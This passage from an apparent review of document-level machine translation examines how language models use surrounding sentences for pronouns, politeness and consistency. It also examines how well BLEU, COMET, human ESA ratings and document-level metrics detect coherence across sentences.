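| EuroLLM 9B | 29.7% | 24.5% | 21.8% | 29.6% |
| Llama-2 7B | 9.7% | 2.3% | 22.1% | 26.1% |

The ranking on pronouns is almost the reverse of the ranking on overall quality. The small system had the lowest COMET score on the talks when all systems had the true context, but it was by far the best at pronouns. With the true context, the language models got between 26% and 36% of the German pronouns right, about what random guessing among three pronouns would give. In French, the small system scored 65% and the language models 30–40%.

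Part of the gap may have little to do with context. The language models translated the film subtitles in this test poorly overall. EuroLLM's COMET score on them was 61.5 without context and fell to 43.7 with the true context, compared with 86.3 on the talks. A garbled translation will often lack the right pronoun even if the model used the earlier sentences correctly. NLLB scored 41.6% without context, and the researchers suspect it had seen the test items in training.

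Changing the noun's gender lowered accuracy by 3 to 8 points in German and 7 to 11 in French. If the original pronoun still counted as the right answer, a system that relied entirely on the noun should have switched to the new gender and got nearly every item wrong. The small drops therefore suggest that the noun had a weak influence. But the rest of the passage could have revealed the original gender, for example through an earlier pronoun.

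The researchers also used attribution to measure how much the noun contributed. If *a*ₜ is the score of input token *t*, the share belonging to a set of tokens *S* within the whole input *X* is:

share(*S*) = Σ *a*ₜ over *S* / Σ *a*ₜ over *X*

They calculated the scores in two ways, by tracing contributions through the model's layers and by deleting tokens and measuring the change. Both times they supplied two sentence pairs of context and the correct translation up to the pronoun. EuroLLM and TowerInstruct 7B were the best translators of the five models they analysed, but gave the noun a smaller share than the other three did. TowerInstruct 7B gave the largest share of any model to the context as a whole, so it was responding to the earlier text without concentrating on the noun.

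The study left out larger commercial models because attribution needs access to a model's internals. Larger models may cope better with irrelevant context. According to the survey by Appicharla and colleagues, Menglong Cui and colleagues found that models with 14 to 72 billion parameters were less affected by random examples than smaller ones.

### How many sentences help

The same survey describes several studies that looked for the best number of sentences and got different results. Amr Hendy and colleagues varied the window from 1 to 32 sentences with GPT-3.5, and translations improved as the window grew. A 2023 study of French–English translation fine-tuned open models on documents of 5, 10 or 15 sentences, and 10 worked best. Minghao Wu and colleagues used three previous sentences and found that quality suffered when these were the model's own translations, because early mistakes carried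 over into later sentences.

Dou, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Speech Translation Refinement using Large Language Models*, looked for the best passage length for a system that corrects automatic transcripts of English talks along with their German translations. They trained separate versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on passages of one, three, five, seven and nine sentences, so that each version worked with passages of the length it was trained on.

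| Sentences per passage | BLEU | COMET | Word errors in the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.29 | 0.806 | 10.69% |
| 3 | 31.76 | 0.812 | 10.09% |
| 5 | 31.75 | 0.809 | 10.94% |
| 7 | 31.30 | 0.805 | 10.24% |
| 9 | 31.55 | 0.807 | 10.84% |

Three-sentence passages scored best, but five-sentence passages came within 0.01 BLEU points. The error rate for transcripts goes up and down as the passages lengthen, which looks more like chance variation between training runs than an effect of context. These scores come from only 11 talks, which the researchers used to choose the passage length. On 27 other talks, going from one sentence to three gained 0.39 BLEU points, about a quarter of the 1.47-point gain in the table.

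The system cut each talk into separate three-sentence blocks and corrected each block as a whole, so a sentence's context depended on its position in the block. The first sentence had the two after it as context, and the last had the two before it.

Dou and colleagues tested whether the content of the surrounding sentences mattered by replacing them with others. The system scored 32.43 BLEU with the real surrounding sentences, 31.70 with sentences from elsewhere in the same talk, and 31.26 with sentences from other talks. Both replacements scored below the version trained on single sentences, which had reached 32.04. Misleading text therefore accounts for most of the 1.17-point drop with sentences from other talks. Pronoun accuracy fell only from 68.6% to 67.8%.

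Translation systems can choose context by content as well as by distance. In *G2C-MT*, Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared using the four previous sentences as context with using four chosen from anywhere earlier in the document. Their method links sentences that share keywords, have similar meanings or are next to each other, then walks randomly backwards along the links, favouring routes that lead to longer chains. The table gives BLEU scores averaged over six translation directions for software documentation and eight for TED talks.

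| Model and text | No context | Four previous | Four most similar | Four from the walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, documentation | 50.8 | 54.1 | 52.4 | 54.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3, documentation | 49.1 | 52.0 | 50.9 | 52.8 |
| Qwen3 235B, documentation | 49.7 | 51.8 | 51.1 | 52.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, talks | 30.8 | 31.4 | 31.1 | 32.0 |

Using the four previous sentences gave most of the gain, and choosing context sentences more cleverly added less than a point. Context helped far more in the documentation than in the talks, perhaps because manuals repeat technical terms that must be translated the same way each time. The experiment had no random-context control, so some of the gain may come from the context acting as translation examples.

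A short window can miss the passage that makes a word's meaning clear. One sentence in the documentation mentions "posting periods". In accounting software, "posting" means making an entry in the accounts, but the passage that makes this clear comes ten paragraphs earlier. Given the four previous sentences as context, the model translated "posting" with the Chinese word for publishing. When the random walk found the earlier passage, the model used the accounting term.

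### Training on longer passages

O'Brien, Malik and colleagues (2025) studied how long training passages should be. In *DocHPLT*, they collected 124 million pairs of translated web documents and used some to train two language models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained separate versions on single sentences, on passages of two, five and ten sentences, and on whole documents, keeping the total amount of text the same. The target languages were Finnish, Icelandic, Korean, Malayalam and Urdu.

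They tested every version on web documents from their own collection and on WMT24++, a public benchmark that covers 55 languages and dialects. The table gives BLEU scores for two of the ten combinations of model and language.

| Training passages | Llama, Icelandic, web | Llama, Icelandic, WMT24++ | Qwen, Urdu, web | Qwen, Urdu, WMT24++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sentence | 6.51 | 6.06 | 11.05 | 9.16 |
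| 2 sentences | 11.53 | 7.62 | 11.48 | 8.48 |
| 5 sentences | 25.81 | 8.85 | 8.94 | 5.72 |
| 10 sentences | 32.07 | 8.90 | 11.11 | 5.75 |
| Whole documents | 26.38 | 6.55 | 5.05 | 2.44 |

On the web documents, ten-sentence passages gave the best BLEU score in seven of the ten combinations. On WMT24++ there was no clear trend. Single sentences were best in four combinations and ten-sentence passages in three. The WMT24++ documents have about half as many words on average, which O'Brien and colleagues suggest made training on long passages less necessary.

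These results are weak evidence of how much context the models used, because every version translated whole documents in a single pass at test time. The version trained on single sentences had to translate pages of several hundred words, the same length mismatch described earlier for windows of sentences. The jump from 6.51 to 32.07 in Icelandic is many times larger than the gains from context in the other studies, and better pronouns and more consistent terms could hardly account for it. More likely, the model learned from longer training passages to produce a long translation without breaking down.

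The mismatch doesn't explain everything, though. Versions trained on whole documents had no such mismatch, yet they scored below the ten-sentence versions in all ten combinations on both test sets. Translating the test documents in passages of each version's training length would have separated the effect of the mismatch from that of training length.

### Discourse dependency

All these experiments average over sentences that need very different amounts of context. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *Discourse Dependency*, tried to sort sentences by that need before any system translates them. Their measure, discourse dependency (DDP), counts how many sentences back a sentence's names and pronouns refer. A program finds the names and pronouns in the English text and applies these rules:

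- For a name, the distance runs back to its first mention in the document. A first mention counts as 0.
- For a pronoun, the distance runs to the most recent name or noun that matches it in gender and number. If that is a name, the program adds the name's own distance to its first mention. A pronoun with no match counts as 1.
- The sentence's DDP is the largest of these distances.

The paper's example is a passage of five sentences:

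| Sentence | Farthest reference | DDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1. John arrived. | None | 0 |
| 2. He looked tired. | "He" to John in sentence 1 | 1 |
| 3. The manager greeted him. | "him" to John in sentence 1 | 2 |
| 4. John smiled. | "John" to his first mention in sentence 1 | 3 |
| 5. She offered him coffee. | "him" to John in sentence 4, plus 3 from there to sentence 1 | 4 |

The researchers checked the program by comparing DDP with human annotations of which words refer to the same thing in 80 English documents. The correlation was 0.81. DDP was lower than the human figure in 86.4% of segments, equal in 12.8% and higher in 0.8%. The researchers therefore call DDP a lower bound and treat a high score as confirmation that a segment needs distant context.

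The needed context is often much nearer than the first mention, so that conclusion doesn't follow. In the example, sentence 5 has a DDP of 4, but a translator can tell from sentences 3 and 4 alone that "she" is the manager and "him" is John. The gap between DDP and the context needed grows with the length of the text. If a novel names its heroine in the first sentence and in nearly every later one, sentence 300 has a DDP of 299, even though her name also appears in sentence 299.

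The comparison with human annotations can't reveal this problem, because the human distance also runs to the farthest mention. The comparison shows that the program traces chains of references fairly well, but not that a translator has to follow each chain to its start. The paper's introduction describes DDP as the largest distance between "successive mentions", which would be closer to the context a translator needs, but the rules calculate the distance to the farthest mention.

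Repeated labels can also raise the score. In the paper's example of a series of football posts, one post has a DDP of 7 because the hashtag #MLS first appeared seven sentences earlier. A translator can copy the hashtag without reading the earlier posts.

A distant first mention can still matter when it holds information that later ones lack, such as a character's rank or gender. DDP is probably best understood as a measure of how long a text has been about the same people and things. Average DDP varies greatly by genre. In WMT24++, it was 52.8 for literary texts, 9.7 for news and 3.8 for social media. In WMT25, a newer benchmark with longer stories, the literary average was 222.6. In the English–Korean part of WMT24++, 44.5% of the segments (units of one or more sentences) had a DDP of 0.

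### Five kinds of context, by distance

Ahrii Kim and colleagues then tested whether models benefit more from context as DDP rises. Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, revised existing machine translations from English into Korean. Korean often omits subjects and marks the relationship between speakers, so it can require information from other sentences. Each model worked with five kinds of context:

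| Context given | Length of GPT-5.4's input, relative to no context |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0 |
| The five previous segments | 3.0 |
| The five most similar segments | 3.4 |
| A description of the genre, participants and formality | 1.6 |
| The whole document | 49.5 |

Four professional translators ranked the machine versions alongside revisions by human translators, on two sets of about 500 segments. Where DDP was below about 10, they preferred several of the machine versions to the human ones. Above that, their preference for the human versions grew steadily as DDP rose. For segments with a DDP of 15 or more, the human versions scored 0.35 points higher on a four-point scale than the machine versions made with five previous segments. Below 15, the difference was only 0.05 and not statistically significant.

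None of the context strategies closed the gap. The five previous segments gave better results than the whole document at nearly all distances, even though the whole document included them. The previous segments also gave better results than the similar segments and the written description.

The researchers conclude that models can't pick out the distant text they need, but genre could also explain the result. The literary segments had a median DDP of 44, compared with 4 for news and 0 for social media, so most of the high-scoring segments were probably fiction. All the fiction came from eight documents. Human translators may have been better at literary style. Because the distance to a first mention grows as a text goes on, DDP also partly measures how late in the document a segment comes.

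One of the paper's examples suggests that models use nearby context poorly. In one segment of a story, the narrator refers to a character called Ivory as "they". The machine versions in the example translated "they" as a Korean plural, whatever context the model had, while the human translator wrote Ivory's name. The segment has a DDP of 54, but the segment just before it contains the name twice. The models that received the previous segments had the name and still got the reference wrong.

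### Reasoning before translating

In that experiment, the researchers switched off the models' reasoning modes, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Ataee, Huart and Popescu-Belis (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models*, tested whether such steps help. They gave 12 language models the hand-made English–French items by Rachel Bawden and colleagues mentioned earlier, in which the right translation of a sentence depends on how the previous one was translated into French.

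In a sentence about being glad to see a river again, for example, "it" must become *la* if "river" was translated as the feminine *rivière* and *le* if it was translated as the masculine *fleuve*. Other items test whether a system translates a repeated word, such as "attack", with the same French word both times.

In the first test, the models chose between a right and a wrong translation. One prompt contained only the instruction to choose, and another listed steps, including finding the words in the first sentence that the pronoun refers to. The table shows accuracy on 100 items of each kind that the researchers had not used to design the prompts.

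| Model | Pronouns, plain prompt | Pronouns, with steps | Wording, plain prompt | Wording, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 97% | 94% | 96% |
| GPT-4 | 95% | 88% | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 88% | 84% | 92% | 94% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft, open) | 92% | 87% | 91% | 92% |

GPT-4o improved on pronouns, and the other three models got worse. The steps raised Phi-4's score by 4 points on the items used to design the prompts but lowered it by 5 on the new ones, so differences of this size may be due to chance.

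Reasoning looked more useful when the models wrote the translations themselves. On the pronoun items, it raised BLEU by about 5 points for GPT-4o and 4 for GPT-4, but their COMET scores hardly changed. Phi-4's BLEU rose from 43 to 49 and its COMET from 0.88 to 0.91. The researchers did not count correct pronouns in these translations, so the gains could partly come from other words matching the reference more closely.

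Weaker models often did worse with reasoning. The BLEU score of Llama 3.2, which has about 3 billion parameters, fell from 27 to 23. The models that translated best without reasoning tended to gain most from it, a pattern the researchers call "wise get wiser". The correlation between a model's BLEU score without reasoning and its gain from reasoning was 0.81 on the pronoun items and 0.40 on the wording items.

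The steps also told the models to look for the deciding words in the previous sentence, so an improvement could come from that hint as much as from reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before answering, did not do notably better than the other models. With the extra steps, its largest version's BLEU score on the pronoun items rose from 35 to 39, but its COMET score fell from 0.87 to 0.84.

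## Can translation scores show that context was used?

Most experiments on document-level systems measured the benefit of context with BLEU or COMET. Because both scores average over every word, a system can learn to use context well while its score hardly changes.

### Forty pronouns in 20,000 words

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test set has 1,000 sentences of 20 words each, and that 100 of these sentences begin with a pronoun whose form depends on the previous sentence. Without context, a system gets 40 of these pronouns right. With context, it gets 80 right and leaves every other word unchanged. Its pronoun accuracy has doubled, but only 40 of its 20,000 words have changed.

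BLEU combines the shares of the system's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the reference. Each corrected pronoun is the first word of its sentence, so it can add at most one match at each length:

| Length of sequence | Sequences in the test set | Matching, without context | Matching, with context (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 20,000 | 65.0% | 65.2% |
| 2 words | 19,000 | 40.0% | 40.2% |
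| 3 words | 18,000 | 26.0% | 26.2% |
| 4 words | 17,000 | 18.0% | 18.2% |

BLEU is the fourth root of the product of the four shares, with a penalty for short translations that does not apply here. It rises from 33.2 to at most 33.5, and two training runs of the same system can easily differ by that much. In a real case, Voita and colleagues' two systems had almost equal BLEU scores but very different accuracy on politeness.

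Nobody knows exactly how diluted such effects are in standard test sets. Post and Junczys-Dowmunt wrote that the frequency of context-dependent words in these sets is unknown, but expected it to be low. The frequency depends on the text. In *BlonDe* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2021), professional translators checked machine translations of Chinese web novels into English and found that 71.9% of the sentences contained an error that broke coherence with other sentences. Most of these errors were inconsistencies, often in names or tenses.

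BLEU can give the worse translation a higher score even when such errors are common. In a four-sentence passage from Jiang and colleagues, one system changes the heroine's name from Qiao to Joe, calls her "he" and switches to the present tense. It scores 41.5, while a system that gets the name, pronouns and tenses right scores 35.9. The first system gets many matches because its opening sentence is identical to the reference.

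### Judging sentences and judging articles

Human raters can miss the same errors if they judge sentences one at a time. In 2018, Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced that their system had reached human parity on Chinese–English news, meaning that ratings of its translations did not differ significantly from ratings of professional translations. Their raters were bilingual crowd workers who scored single sentences.

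Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, gave the same translations to professional translators. Each translator compared human and machine versions of 50 articles and 104 separate sentences, and could call a tie. One group had the Chinese text and judged which version conveyed its meaning better, while the other had only the translations and judged which was better English.

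| Question | Text shown | Machine better | Tie | Human better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Meaning | Whole articles | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Quality of English | Single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Quality of English | Whole articles | 22% | 29% | 50% |

When raters judged the meaning of single sentences, they slightly preferred the machine translation, but the difference could easily be due to chance. When they judged whole articles, they significantly preferred the human translation, so the evidence that the machine matched human translators disappeared. One article was about an app that the human translator consistently called "WeChat Move the Car". The machine gave it three names in six sentences, including "Twitter Move Car", though each name might seem acceptable in isolation.

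Raters also have more chances to notice any difference in quality when they read a whole article, including errors within single sentences. This is unlikely to explain the shift in their judgments of meaning, because they leaned toward the machine version when they judged single sentences. But the raters often disagreed with each other, and one of the four who judged meaning preferred the machine version of 26 articles and the human version of 24.

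The machine system translated each sentence separately, so it had no surrounding context to use. The experiment shows how much text raters need to notice certain errors, but it does not measure how well a context-aware system uses its context.

### Documents assembled from several systems

WMT, an annual conference that compares translation systems, has since moved towards whole documents. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi et al., 2025) reports that professional annotators used Error Span Annotation (ESA) for all but two language pairs that year. In ESA, a rater with the full document on screen marks the errors in each segment as major or minor and scores the segment from 0 to 100. The document's score is the average of its segment scores.

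Early signs suggested that showing annotators the document might not change their scores much. *On User Interfaces for Large-Scale Document-Level Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Outputs* (2021) analysed WMT ratings for eight language pairs. Annotators rarely changed a segment's score when they could, and averaged segment scores reasonably approximated document ratings.

Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026), in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, tested the assumption directly. They used 23 English documents (news, social media and fiction) from WMT 2025, with Korean translations by nine systems and a human translator. Ten professional translators scored the segments in three settings:

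- **Isolated:** the segment alone.
- **Coherent:** the segment in a document translated entirely by one system or by the human.
- **Mixed:** the segment in a document whose segments came from several randomly chosen translators.

Two raters scored each of the 3,070 translated segments in each setting, a total of 18,420 judgements. They did not know that some documents were mixed.

Mixing noticeably damages Korean text because the verb at the end of a sentence shows how formally the writer is addressing the reader. In one mixed passage, three consecutive sentences go from plain to formal polite to informal polite. If raters took coherence into account, they should have given mixed documents lower scores and marked more errors in them.

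| Setting | Mean score | Errors marked per segment | Major errors per segment | Seconds per segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated | 85.56 | 2.36 | 0.63 | 76 |
| Coherent | 86.11 | 2.31 | 0.55 | 61 |
| Mixed | 86.93 | 2.37 | 0.53 | 56 |

The mixed documents scored slightly higher than the coherent ones. Raters also did not mark more errors near segment boundaries, where the switches between systems occur. The 14 automatic metrics gave mixed and coherent documents nearly the same scores, but six of them score each segment alone, so mixing could hardly have affected them.

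A control experiment tested whether readers can notice the mixing. Three researchers compared 102 pairs of six-segment passages without knowing how the team had made them. Each pair had one coherent passage and one mixed passage. The researchers were asked which one read like the work of a single consistent translator, and they chose the coherent passage in 89 pairs (87.3%).

### The protocol or the raters?

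Kim and colleagues conclude that annotators can tell when a passage doesn't hold together, but that ESA gives them no place to record it, because every score and marked error belongs to one segment. When a text switches from formal to informal between two segments, neither segment is wrong by itself.

They also argue that raters used the context when it was coherent and judged each segment separately when it was not. A system's scores on isolated segments explained 52% of the variation in its scores in mixed documents, but only 20% in coherent ones. Rater strictness might also explain the difference. In a coherent document, one strict rater lowers the scores of all the system's segments, whereas mixing spreads those segments over several documents and often several raters.

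The control doesn't fully separate the effect of the protocol from that of the raters. The ten translators did not take part in it. Its participants saw the two passages side by side and were asked directly about consistency, whereas a translator scoring a mixed document had no coherent version to compare it with.

The translators' written instructions also told them to mark breaks in terminology, speech level and logical flow, and to lower the segment's score. Some translators may not have noticed the breaks, while others may have considered them too minor to mark.

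### Testing the margin of three points

To show that two scores are equivalent, researchers choose the largest difference they would consider negligible and check whether the data rule out anything larger. Kim and colleagues chose three points out of 100. That margin is generous, since Gemini 2.5 Pro beat GPT-4.1 by only 2.8 points on the coherent documents.

The main result does not depend on this margin, however. The 90% confidence interval for the average difference between coherent and mixed documents runs from 2.05 points in favour of the mixed documents to 0.04 points in favour of the coherent ones, which excludes a penalty for incoherence of one point or more.

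Some individual systems' scores changed more than the averages did. GemTrans scored 82.80 in its own coherent documents and 86.47 in mixed ones. The two rankings of systems had an agreement of 0.78, where 1 means identical, but the confidence interval extended down to 0.54, below the team's threshold of 0.667. The evidence that coherence has no effect is therefore stronger for average scores than for rankings.

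The margins for the automatic metrics are less consistent. For MetricX, which has a 25-point scale, the team allowed a difference of 0.5 points on segments but 3 points on documents. The mixed documents scored better by 0.63 and 0.69 points on the two document versions of MetricX, so these results would have failed the equivalence test with a 0.5-point margin.

Kim and colleagues tested only English–Korean translation and only ESA, not schemes with explicit categories for document-level errors. They chose Korean because inconsistency is very noticeable in it, which makes the null result more striking. Two works of fiction supplied 44.6% of the judgements.

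Mixing also disrupts only consistency. It does not add mistranslated pronouns, which a rater could mark as errors within one segment. A system that uses context to translate pronouns correctly might therefore still get a higher ESA score.

### Metrics that receive several sentences

One remedy is to give automatic metrics more text, and WMT (2026) made metrics that score translations in context a primary focus of its evaluation task. The simplest document-level metric, d-BLEU, counts matching word sequences over a whole document instead of sentence by sentence, but it doesn't measure whether the sentences fit together.

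doc-COMET, introduced by Vernikos, Thompson and Mathur (2022), in *Embarrassingly Easy Document-Level MT Metrics*, places the two previous sentences before the current one when it computes word vectors. It then discards the vectors for the earlier sentences and scores only the current one. Across four metrics that they extended in this way, agreement with expert ratings improved in 18 of 24 comparisons, though only seven of the 24 differences were statistically significant.

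The standard version of doc-COMET uses the human reference as context for the system's sentence, so that the system's earlier mistakes don't distort the score. Vernikos and colleagues note that it therefore cannot measure how well the system's own sentences follow one another. For the same reason, it could not have detected the mixing in the Korean documents.

Their version without a reference uses the system's own earlier sentences, and it was more accurate with context in targeted tests. On the German pronouns in ContraPro, its accuracy rose from 48.4% to 74.2% when it had the two previous sentences. On 200 English–French items about word senses, its accuracy rose from 50% to 68%.

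SLIDE, by Raunak, Post and Kocmi (2023), runs an ordinary reference-free metric on blocks of several sentences and averages the results. Across 274 pairs of translation systems, the underlying metric agreed with human raters on which system was better 77.0% of the time with single sentences and 84.3% with blocks of six. The second figure is about the same as COMET's with a human reference (83.9%).

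All the systems in that comparison translated single sentences, so their SLIDE scores could not have reflected any use of context. Raunak and colleagues think the extra source text helped the metric disambiguate sentences. On the Korean documents, SLIDE scored coherent text only 0.0016 higher than mixed text, on a scale from 0 to 1.

A metric can agree better with raters and still miss broken context, especially if the raters' own scores don't account for it. *MetaDocEval* (Dahan, Bawden and Yvon, 2026) tests for this by damaging machine translations into French, Spanish and German and checking whether metrics score the originals higher. It switches past tenses, replaces repeated words with synonyms, or swaps conjunctions for near-equivalents. Random guessing would pick the original 50% of the time. The table compares BERTScore, which measures similarity to a reference, with CometKiwi, a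 version of COMET that needs no reference.

| Metric and text scored at once | Tenses | Repeated words | Conjunctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore, 1 sentence | 66% | 79% | 77% |
| BERTScore, 9 sentences | 68% | 79% | 76% |
| CometKiwi, 1 sentence | 32% | 38% | 34% |
| CometKiwi, 9 sentences | 52% | 58% | 50% |

BERTScore did well because it could match words to the reference. The original word appeared in the reference in 56% of the synonym items, compared with 4.5% for its replacement, so the metric could prefer the original without considering the rest of the document. CometKiwi improved with context but ended up close to chance.

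An error also affects the score less in a longer passage. GEMBA-MQM, which asks a language model to find errors, detected missing sentences 93% of the time in blocks of three sentences and 75% in blocks of nine. Dahan and colleagues recommend blocks of about three sentences as a compromise. Some of their edits are mild, such as replacing the second use of the French word *crise* with *tourmente* ("turmoil"), which a reader might not consider an error.

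### Tests of single phenomena

Another remedy is to score only the features that context affects. Contrastive test sets do this with prepared items. BlonDe scores a system's own output by counting how many of the reference's names, verb tenses, pronouns and linking words the translation reproduces. In the passage about Qiao, it gives the better translation 59.8 and the worse one 17.4, whereas BLEU ranks the worse one higher.

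In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, BlonDe correlated at 0.42 with ratings of how well multi-sentence passages conveyed the meaning, compared with 0.34 for BLEU. But Vernikos and colleagues found that BlonDe agreed with expert ratings of whole systems much less than most neural metrics did. It also depends on English grammar tools and would not catch a change in Korean politeness. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), a study of translation for 1,600 languages, found that automatic metrics generally agreed with raters but missed problems with register and with coherence across a paragraph.

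### Comparing whole passages

The clearest evidence that an evaluation method reacts to broken consistency comes from direct comparison. Raters who compared passages side by side identified the mixed one in most pairs, whereas the 14 metrics and the ten professional translators using ESA gave mixed and coherent documents nearly the same scores. Läubli and colleagues' raters also changed their preference when they compared whole articles.

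A consistent passage doesn't prove that a system used context. A system that always uses the plain Korean form will be consistent in that respect even if it translates every sentence separately. To test whether context made a difference, raters could compare two translations by the same system, one made with the true preceding text and the other with unrelated text. For such tests, *On Measuring Context Utilization in Document-Level MT Systems* recommends texts with many context-dependent words. On other texts, two equally good translations might only mean that the passage didn't need the context.

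## Do the measurements carry over to other languages and tasks?

Most of the word-sense experiments described so far used English, and many of the translation experiments went from English into German or French. Their results may change with the language, the task, the kind of text or the model. To test one of these, researchers have to vary it and keep the other three the same:

- For languages, they need comparable texts in each language, systems trained in the same way and a random-context control for every language. Without the control, a difference between languages could come from the measuring tools.
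- For tasks, one model has to do both tasks on the same words with the same context.
- For text types, one model has to process several kinds of text in one language, with passages long enough for the longest context in the test.
- For models, several models have to answer the same items with the same prompts.

A finding carries over if the same pattern appears in other languages and tasks, even if the scores differ. For example, a second sentence of context might always help less than the first. Few studies fully meet these conditions.

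### Fourteen target languages

The widest comparison of languages is in *When Does Translation Require Context?* The researchers trained a small system to translate from English into each of 14 languages, using about 114,000 sentence pairs per language from TED talks. They then measured each word's gain from context (P-CXMI) on 3,385 test sentences per language, using up to three preceding sentences of the human translation as context.

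They first averaged P-CXMI for each part of speech, rather than starting from a list of known difficulties. This showed, for example, that context helps with Arabic dual pronouns, which refer to exactly two people or things. Dual pronouns averaged 0.057, compared with 0.016 for ordinary third-person plural pronouns. Next they looked for individual vocabulary items with high averages, and finally for single occurrences with very high values. Omitted verbs can show up only in that last step, because almost any verb can be omitted.

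The table shows average gains for some of the languages. The researchers reported no separate figures for second- and third-person pronouns in Japanese, whose speakers tend to avoid them.

| Translation into | All tokens | "You" | Third-person pronouns | Punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.005 | 0.222 | 0.026 | 0.007 |
| Hebrew | 0.023 | 0.108 | 0.031 | 0.019 |
| Russian | 0.015 | 0.103 | 0.042 | 0.017 |
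| French | 0.021 | 0.037 | 0.024 | 0.001 |
| Spanish | 0.011 | −0.020 | −0.009 | 0.012 |
| Turkish | 0.014 | −0.026 | 0.008 | 0.022 |
| Chinese | 0.057 | 0.009 | 0.045 | 0.106 |
| Japanese | 0.059 | | | 0.353 |

Translating English "you" requires context for different reasons in different languages. A translator working into German or Russian has to choose between a familiar and a polite form. Hebrew has no such distinction, but its words for "you" differ with the gender of the person addressed, so earlier sentences help too.

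The French average combines a gain of 0.357 for singular forms such as *tu* with a loss of 0.008 for plural forms, which include the polite *vous*. The system probably writes *vous* unless the context suggests otherwise, so it matters mainly when the speaker uses *tu*.

Spanish pronouns gained nothing, but Spanish speakers often drop the subject pronoun and show by the verb ending whether they are being familiar or polite. When the researchers counted such verbs as well as pronouns, the words that mark politeness gained 0.077, more than in any other language except Russian (0.107).

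Gender has a similar effect. Third-person pronouns gained only 0.008 in Turkish, where they do not show gender.

The averages over all tokens are a poor guide to how much context each language needs. Japanese, Arabic and Chinese had the three highest averages, but they were also the only languages in which punctuation gained more than 0.022. The preceding sentences probably showed the system whether the translator ended subtitles with a full stop, which helps predict the reference translation but has little to do with its meaning.

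The pattern for word classes is more consistent across languages. Nouns gained at most 0.012 in every language except Romanian, where they gained 0.044. Pronouns gained more than nouns in 11 of the 14 languages. The exceptions were Romanian, Spanish and Japanese, and Spanish and Japanese speakers often leave pronouns out.

These results come from a single training run per language, with no random-context control. Some of the systems were also very weak, with the Japanese and Korean ones scoring about 7 BLEU.

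### Counting what each language requires

The group's MuDA programs tag context-dependent words, and native speakers checked the tags in eight languages. At least 88% of the tags were correct for every phenomenon except omitted words, where the share of correct tags ranged from 26% for Korean to 78% for Chinese.

In the talks, MuDA tagged 3,328 words for politeness in Japanese, almost one per sentence, but only 839 in French and 86 in Spanish. It tagged 221 in Korean, although Korean verb endings mark politeness much as Japanese ones do. The Japanese word list includes common sentence endings such as *desu* and *masu*, while the Korean list is mostly pronouns and honorific nouns.

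MuDA also tags no pronouns in Russian, because the researchers had no list of ambiguous Russian pronouns. Yet Russian nouns have grammatical gender, and third-person pronouns gained more from context in Russian than in German. Differences in tag counts between languages are therefore partly due to differences in the lists.

A comparison within each language avoids this problem. In April 2021, the researchers translated the talks with DeepL, a commercial service, both as whole documents and one sentence at a time, and calculated F1 on the tagged words. F1 on pronouns was higher with whole documents in all seven languages that DeepL offered and MuDA tagged for pronouns. The gain was largest in German, from 0.608 to 0.706, and smallest in Italian, from 0.543 to 0.551.

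With context, politeness scores improved in seven of ten languages but got worse in Portuguese, Romanian and Chinese. The Chinese score fell from 0.729 to 0.664. Even within one commercial service, context can evidently improve politeness in some languages and worsen it in others.

### Counting links in German and Hindi

Appicharla and colleagues measured the fertility of each source word, which is the number of words in a human translation that a program linked to it. If the program links "it" in the subtitle about the tangled hair to *Sie*, "it" has a fertility of 1. If an added sentence leads the program to link *Sie* to "bat" instead, the fertility of "it" falls to 0.

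The full results for pronouns also cover English to German, and show what happened when the added sentence was the next one.

| Direction | Fertility, no context | Previous sentence | Next sentence | Random sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 0.82 | −13.4% | −13.4% | −8.5% |
| English to German | 0.81 | −12.3% | −13.6% | −7.4% |
| English to Hindi | 0.87 | −11.5% | −11.5% | −11.5% |

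In both German directions, the previous sentence lowered fertility by 4.9 points more than a random sentence did. This is some evidence that German and English pronouns are connected to nearby text.

The paper gives fertility to only two decimal places, so rounding could hide a difference of up to about one point between the true and random sentences for Hindi, but not a difference as large as the one for German. Without the random sentences, the three directions would have looked alike.

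One possible reason is that the linking program works less well on Hindi. Another is that the German data came from TED talks and the Hindi data from conversations. Because the language and the type of text changed together, these explanations cannot be separated. Linking Hindi translations of the same TED talks would help distinguish them.

The researchers conclude that function words, such as pronouns and auxiliary verbs, give up more links to the context than content words do in all three directions. Subtracting the effect of the random sentence weakens this conclusion:

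| Extra fall with the true previous sentence | Function words | Content words |
|---|---|---|
| German to English | 1.9 points | 1.9 points |
| English to German | 2.7 points | 2.1 points |
| English to Hindi | 0.4 points | 2.0 points |

Much of the apparent agreement between languages may therefore come from the linking program, but the separate result for German and English pronouns still holds after the subtraction.

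### Word senses outside English

Pasini, Raganato and Navigli (2021) noted in *XL-WSD* that word-sense disambiguation was largely unexplored in languages other than English, so they released test sets in 18 languages from six language families, all using the BabelNet sense inventory. Large multilingual models still did poorly on languages with few resources.

Some knowledge of word senses carries over from English. *XL-WiC* (2020) reports that models trained only on English examples were competitive at telling word meanings apart in other languages, even distant ones. *Combating the Curse of Multilinguality in Cross-Lingual WSD* (2023) reports that training on machine-translated examples in the target language worked less well than using a multilingual model with no examples in that language.

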